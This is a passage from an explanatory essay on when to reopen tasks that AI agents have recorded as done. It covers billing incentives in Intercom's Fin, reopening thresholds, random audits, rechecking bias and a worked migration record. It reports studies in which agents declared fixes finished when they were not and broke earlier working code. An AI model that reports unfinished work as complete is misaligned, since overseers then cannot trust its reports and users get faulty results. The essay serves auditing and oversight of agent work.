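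None of this shows that Intercom trains Fin to exploit silence, and businesses can stop using Fin if they find that their customers are unhappy. As a further safeguard, Intercom removes the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation. But the charge stays if the customer telephones instead, and starting a new conversation could add a second charge, because Intercom charges once per conversation.

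Intercom also sells Fin for screening potential buyers. It charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when Fin finds that the prospect doesn't, so Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin approves someone. The sales staff who receive the prospects will soon notice if many are unsuitable. But when a support customer stops replying, the business can't tell whether the problem was solved unless it checks. If Intercom bills it for 600 assumed resolutions in a month, it could contact 100 of those customers at random. If 20 of the 100 still have the problem, the business has probably paid for about 120 resolutions that never happened. For refunds and cancellations, it could check its own database instead, and ask for a contract under which it pays only when the change appears there.

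## Reopening a task after it has been closed

People discover some mistakes only after the company has recorded the task as done. For example, the accountant may find in January that the converted scripts leave out an annual fee that wasn't in any of the March bills. If nobody can change the task's status, the record stays wrong and nobody is assigned to fix the scripts. A closing is provisional if the task can be reopened because of new evidence, and final otherwise.

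### When a closing has to be final

The decision to close a task can stay provisional until money or messages leave the company or other people build on the work. For example, once a customer has paid a wrong bill, reopening the billing task can only start a correction, such as a refund.

Often the company can close the task and postpone the irreversible step. The delay is worthwhile if

chance that the closing is false × chance that the mistake surfaces during the delay × loss > cost of the delay

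If 2% of closings are mistaken, half of those mistakes are discovered within a week, and each mistake costs $8,000, then a week's delay is worth up to $80 per task.

Finality can also be useful in itself. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a regulator that learns how harmful an activity is only after a firm has started it, when undoing it is expensive, and works out when the regulator should commit in advance to not reviewing the activity again. A team that will spend months building on the new database library needs a similar commitment. The company could promise never to return to the old library after the first month, but still accept reports of wrong bills.

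### What a missed mistake does to later work

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when agents build on their own unchecked work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, each based on changes the developers had made. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, continued from the code it had left earlier, and submitted when it believed it had finished. Hidden tests then checked the new request and all the earlier ones, but the agent never received the results.

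On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of 20-request chains, where the final code had to pass every hidden test. These figures alone don't show that one mistake leads to others, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% of chains in which the agents never missed a request or broke an earlier test. The 51% also includes chains in which the agents made mistakes and recovered.

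Changing the code that a request builds on gives better evidence. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, success rates on the next request differed by less than 4 percentage points between code written by the agent and code written by the human developers. An unnoticed mistake in the earlier work had a much larger effect. The table shows how often the next request failed its own tests, excluding failures carried over from earlier work.

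| Code underneath the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's work, after a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| The agent's work, with an unnoticed mistake | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The developers' work, for the same requests as in the second row | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The agent's work, after it repaired the mistake | 5.7% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

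The third row is needed because the requests that follow a mistake may be harder than average. For Fable 5, the harder requests explain about half of the rise, and the remaining 8.7 points could be due to chance. For Kimi K3, the broken code explains the whole rise. The last row is encouraging, but the mistakes that agents repair may be the ones that do the least damage.

*ChainSWE* (2026) tested agents on several bugs in succession. In 48% of the failures on later bugs, the agent could fix the same bug when its own earlier errors weren't in the code. That share rose from 43% for the second bug to 52% for the third. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next. The agents more often left out something that a later fix needed than overwrote working code, so they had probably declared many of the earlier fixes finished when they weren't.

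The agents in the 20-request chains ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The agents also broke features they had built themselves. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature from an earlier request. It saw in the project's history that the feature was new, concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve, and redesigned it. Two tests from the earlier request then failed.

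Agents that weren't told about failures eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests, usually within the next request or two. Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent whenever outside verification failed, except after the last request, and gave it one attempt at a repair. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, so even an immediate, correct reopening recovers only part of the loss. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 points.

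Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort of fixing a fault the longer it remained, although engineers often assume there is one. This is compatible with Cuadron and Gupta's result, because they measured failures in work built on a fault rather than the effort of fixing the fault itself. Late discovery probably adds the most work when other tasks depend on the mistake. If nothing else uses a faulty script, repairing it in May may take no more effort than in March, though by then it may have produced two more months of wrong bills.

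### Separate thresholds for closing and reopening

It might seem that a task should reopen as soon as the evidence falls below the level needed to close it. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, show why the two levels should differ. In their model, a planner first pays for research on a product, then decides whether to introduce it, and keeps learning while the product is on sale. If q is the probability that the product is good, the best policy has three thresholds:

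s ≤ z ≤ S

The planner abandons the research if q falls to s, introduces the product if q reaches S, and withdraws it if q later falls to z. The planner can keep a product on sale with evidence too weak to justify introducing it, because continued use produces more information and the planner can still withdraw the product later.

Suppose the company closes a task when it is 95% sure the work is right, and reopens it when that probability falls below 50%. A complaint that is ten times as likely if the work is wrong than if it is right reduces the odds that the work is right from 19:1 to 1.9:1, a probability of 66%. The task stays closed, but someone should investigate. A second, independent complaint of the same strength reduces the probability to 16%, and the task reopens. With a single threshold of 95%, almost any complaint would reopen the task, and a little reassurance would close it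 again.

The model assumes that withdrawal is free and permanent. Reopening a task interrupts other work, which is a reason for a lower threshold, but the company can close the task again. Without regulation, a firm in the model that earns the same whether its product is good or bad introduces the product immediately and never withdraws it. If the firm captures the full benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the damage from a bad one gives it the right incentives. A vendor that only refunds its fee when a customer comes back has a much weaker incentive, because the damage can far exceed the fee.

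### A procedure for reopening

A closed task should be reopened if someone can reproduce a reported failure of one of the original criteria on the version the company accepted. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012) asked Microsoft employees why Windows bug reports were reopened, and received 358 answers. The largest group of answers concerned bugs that were hard to reproduce. Developers closed these reports, then had to return to them when better instructions or more cases arrived. Testers also reopened bugs by mistake because the fix hadn't reached the version they were testing. If nobody can reproduce a reported failure, the report should therefore stay on file with the version number, in case another one arrives.

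A request for something new should start a new task, not reopen the old one. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found that most of the problems in them were "code smells", which are signs of poor design. Bugs were less common but often severe. A bug that violates the task's criteria is a reason to reopen it, but a code smell is a reason only if those criteria included design standards.

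A rejection by a second model isn't enough reason to reopen a task either. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code, and the models' verdicts were right only 53% of the time. If the work is wrong in 7% of closed tasks, a rejection by Claude Opus 5.5, the best of these reviewers, raises the probability that it is wrong to about 18%. A rejection by GPT-6 Astra leaves the probability at about 7%, because that model rejected correct and incorrect code almost equally often. Such reviews can at most help choose which tasks to check properly.

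Anyone affected by the work should be able to request a reopening, including the agent, which may notice its own error during a later task. If a program reproduces the failure, it can grant the request. Otherwise, a named person who doesn't gain from the original closing should decide. At Microsoft, the person who had reported a bug usually approved its closing. Likewise, an accountant who reports a missing fee should confirm the repair.

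The length of the window for reopening a task depends on how soon mistakes become visible. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged code changes by agents for 30 days. A later change repaired a fault in 4.5% of them, and for half of those, the first repair came within a week. The odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes in the same projects and period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The study missed repairs that took longer than 30 days or touched different files, so a month is only a reasonable default for ordinary code. For billing, the window should cover at least the first monthly run, and for annual fees, a full year. After the window ends, a newly found fault can start a new task, but the company should still correct its record of how the first closing turned out.

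The original agent is a sensible first choice to make the repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of repairs came from the agent that had made the faulty change, although the study did not record who noticed the faults. Restoring the agent's original conversation may also make a repair safer. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work had failed, agents still in the same conversation broke it in fewer than 2% of cases, while agents starting afresh broke a working test in roughly 4% to 11%.

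The agent also needs to know what failed. In fresh conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes when told which tests had failed, and 16.8% when told only that verification had failed. After four rounds of the less specific message, it had repaired 28.8%. Naming the tests also led to more changes, and 12% of those repairs broke something else, compared with 7% after the less specific message. If one or two attempts fail after the agent has been told clearly what went wrong, a different model or a person should take over.

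Reopening a conversation doesn't necessarily restore the rule for deciding when the task is finished. According to Anthropic, Claude Code restores a goal that was still active when the session ended, but not one that its evaluator had recorded as achieved. Whoever reopens the migration therefore has to set the goal again, and should add the case that exposed the mistake. Claude Code also resets the turn count, timer and baseline for token use when it restores a goal, so the company needs its own record of the total.

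When a task is reopened, the harness should pause new work that depends on it and mark existing dependent tasks as provisional again. The agent should fix the original mistake before the harness reruns the checks on those tasks. This order matters because unfixed mistakes seem to make later failures more likely. GPT-6 Astra failed 8% of requests that depended on no unfixed mistakes, 16% with one, 30% with two and 40% with three. Some of this increase comes from chains of requests that were difficult throughout, so the figures don't measure the effect of each additional mistake.

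### Random audits

If few tasks are reopened, the work may be good, or people may not be reporting faults. At Microsoft, bugs reported by first-time reporters were among those less likely to be reopened, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these reporters may lack the confidence to dispute a closure. A company can find unreported mistakes by checking a random sample of the tasks it recorded as done.

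If a share f of closings is false, the chance that an audit of n tasks finds at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the company's closings are false, an audit of 149 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the company audits 149 tasks and finds no false closings, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%. This assumes that the audit recognizes every false closing it examines. If it misses half of them, the company needs to audit 299 tasks for the same assurance. The auditor also needs to use a different check from the one that led to the closing.

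An audit can also correct a count based on complaints. Suppose 70 of 1,000 closed tasks are false completions and users report 30 of them. The other 970 tasks contain the remaining 40, so a random audit of 100 of those 970 would find about 4. From the complaints alone, the company would estimate a false completion rate of 3%. Applying the audit's 4% rate to the 970 tasks adds about 39 unreported cases and raises the estimate to 6.9%, close to the true 7%. The estimate is imprecise, because finding 4 in 100 is compatible with about 15 to 95 unreported cases.

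The company can audit a larger share of risky tasks, as long as it weights each group by its true size when calculating the overall rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same project, a change with ten times as many commits (saved steps) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later repair. The company could therefore reasonably use the number of commits or failed attempts to choose additional tasks to inspect.

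### How rechecking changes the success rate

Reopening is a form of optional stopping, because the company chooses which results to recheck after seeing them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tasks were done correctly. The verifier accepts 95% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, and its errors are random. The table shows what the company would record if nobody changed any of the work.

| Which tasks the verifier checks a second time | Recorded success rate |
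|---|---|
| none | 77.0% |
| only those it rejected | 81.8% |
| only those it accepted | 72.3% |
| all of them, using only the second verdict | 77.0% |

Rechecking only the tasks marked as failures raises the recorded success rate, because right and wrong work both get another chance to pass and no success can become a failure. Rechecking only successes lowers the rate. If the rechecking continued indefinitely, the rate would approach 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. In practice, teams raise the rate when they retry failures and lower it when they investigate complaints about finished tasks, and the two effects don't necessarily cancel.

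Because every task received exactly one first verdict, an evaluator who knows the verifier's error rates can use those verdicts to estimate the true share of correct work. If 77% of tasks passed at first, and the verifier passes 95% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, that share is (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 80%. The company should therefore never overwrite the first verdict. It should report success at first closing, success after reopening, and the number of reopenings.

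### A record for the migration

Suppose the migration's 300 files make up 200 modules, and the company closes each module as a separate task. The harness records 184 as done and 16 as unfinished. Over the next 30 days, the accountant reports six faulty modules among the 184. The engineer audits 40 of the other 178 at random and finds two more. The agent repairs seven of these eight, one only after two reopenings, and finishes 11 of the 16 unfinished modules.

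| | Modules | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Done at first closing | 184 | 92% |
| Reopened after a user's report | 6 | 3% |
| Reopened after a random audit of 40 | 2 | 1% |
| Done at first closing and never reopened | 176 | 88% |
| Done after 30 days, including repairs and second attempts | 194 | 97% |
| Number of reopenings | 9 | |

Without the full table, the company could report very different results for the same month. If it retried only the unfinished modules, it would report 195 successes, or 97.5%. If it investigated only the finished ones and hadn't yet repaired them, it would report 88%. The final 97% is probably too high as well. Two faults in 40 audited modules suggest about seven more among the 138 that nobody audited, which would put the true figure at about 93.5%. Because the audit was so small, the number of hidden faults could be anywhere from 2 to 23.

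Each reopening also needs a stated reason. In *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems*, Tagra, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 188,629 bug reports from 47 projects, of which 9,993 (5.3%) had been reopened. They read a sample of 370 reopened reports and found that 24% had been reopened only for bookkeeping, such as updating a field. If that share holds for all the reopened reports, about 4% of all reports were reopened for other reasons. Correcting a module's label should therefore not count as a reopening in the migration's record.

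A fair comparison between agents also requires tracking every task for the same length of time after it is closed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started with 6,774 merged changes but calculated their 30-day rate only from the 4,505 they could observe for the full period. If the company closes half of its modules on the last day of the month and counts reopenings the next morning, those modules will look better than the rest only because nobody has used them yet.
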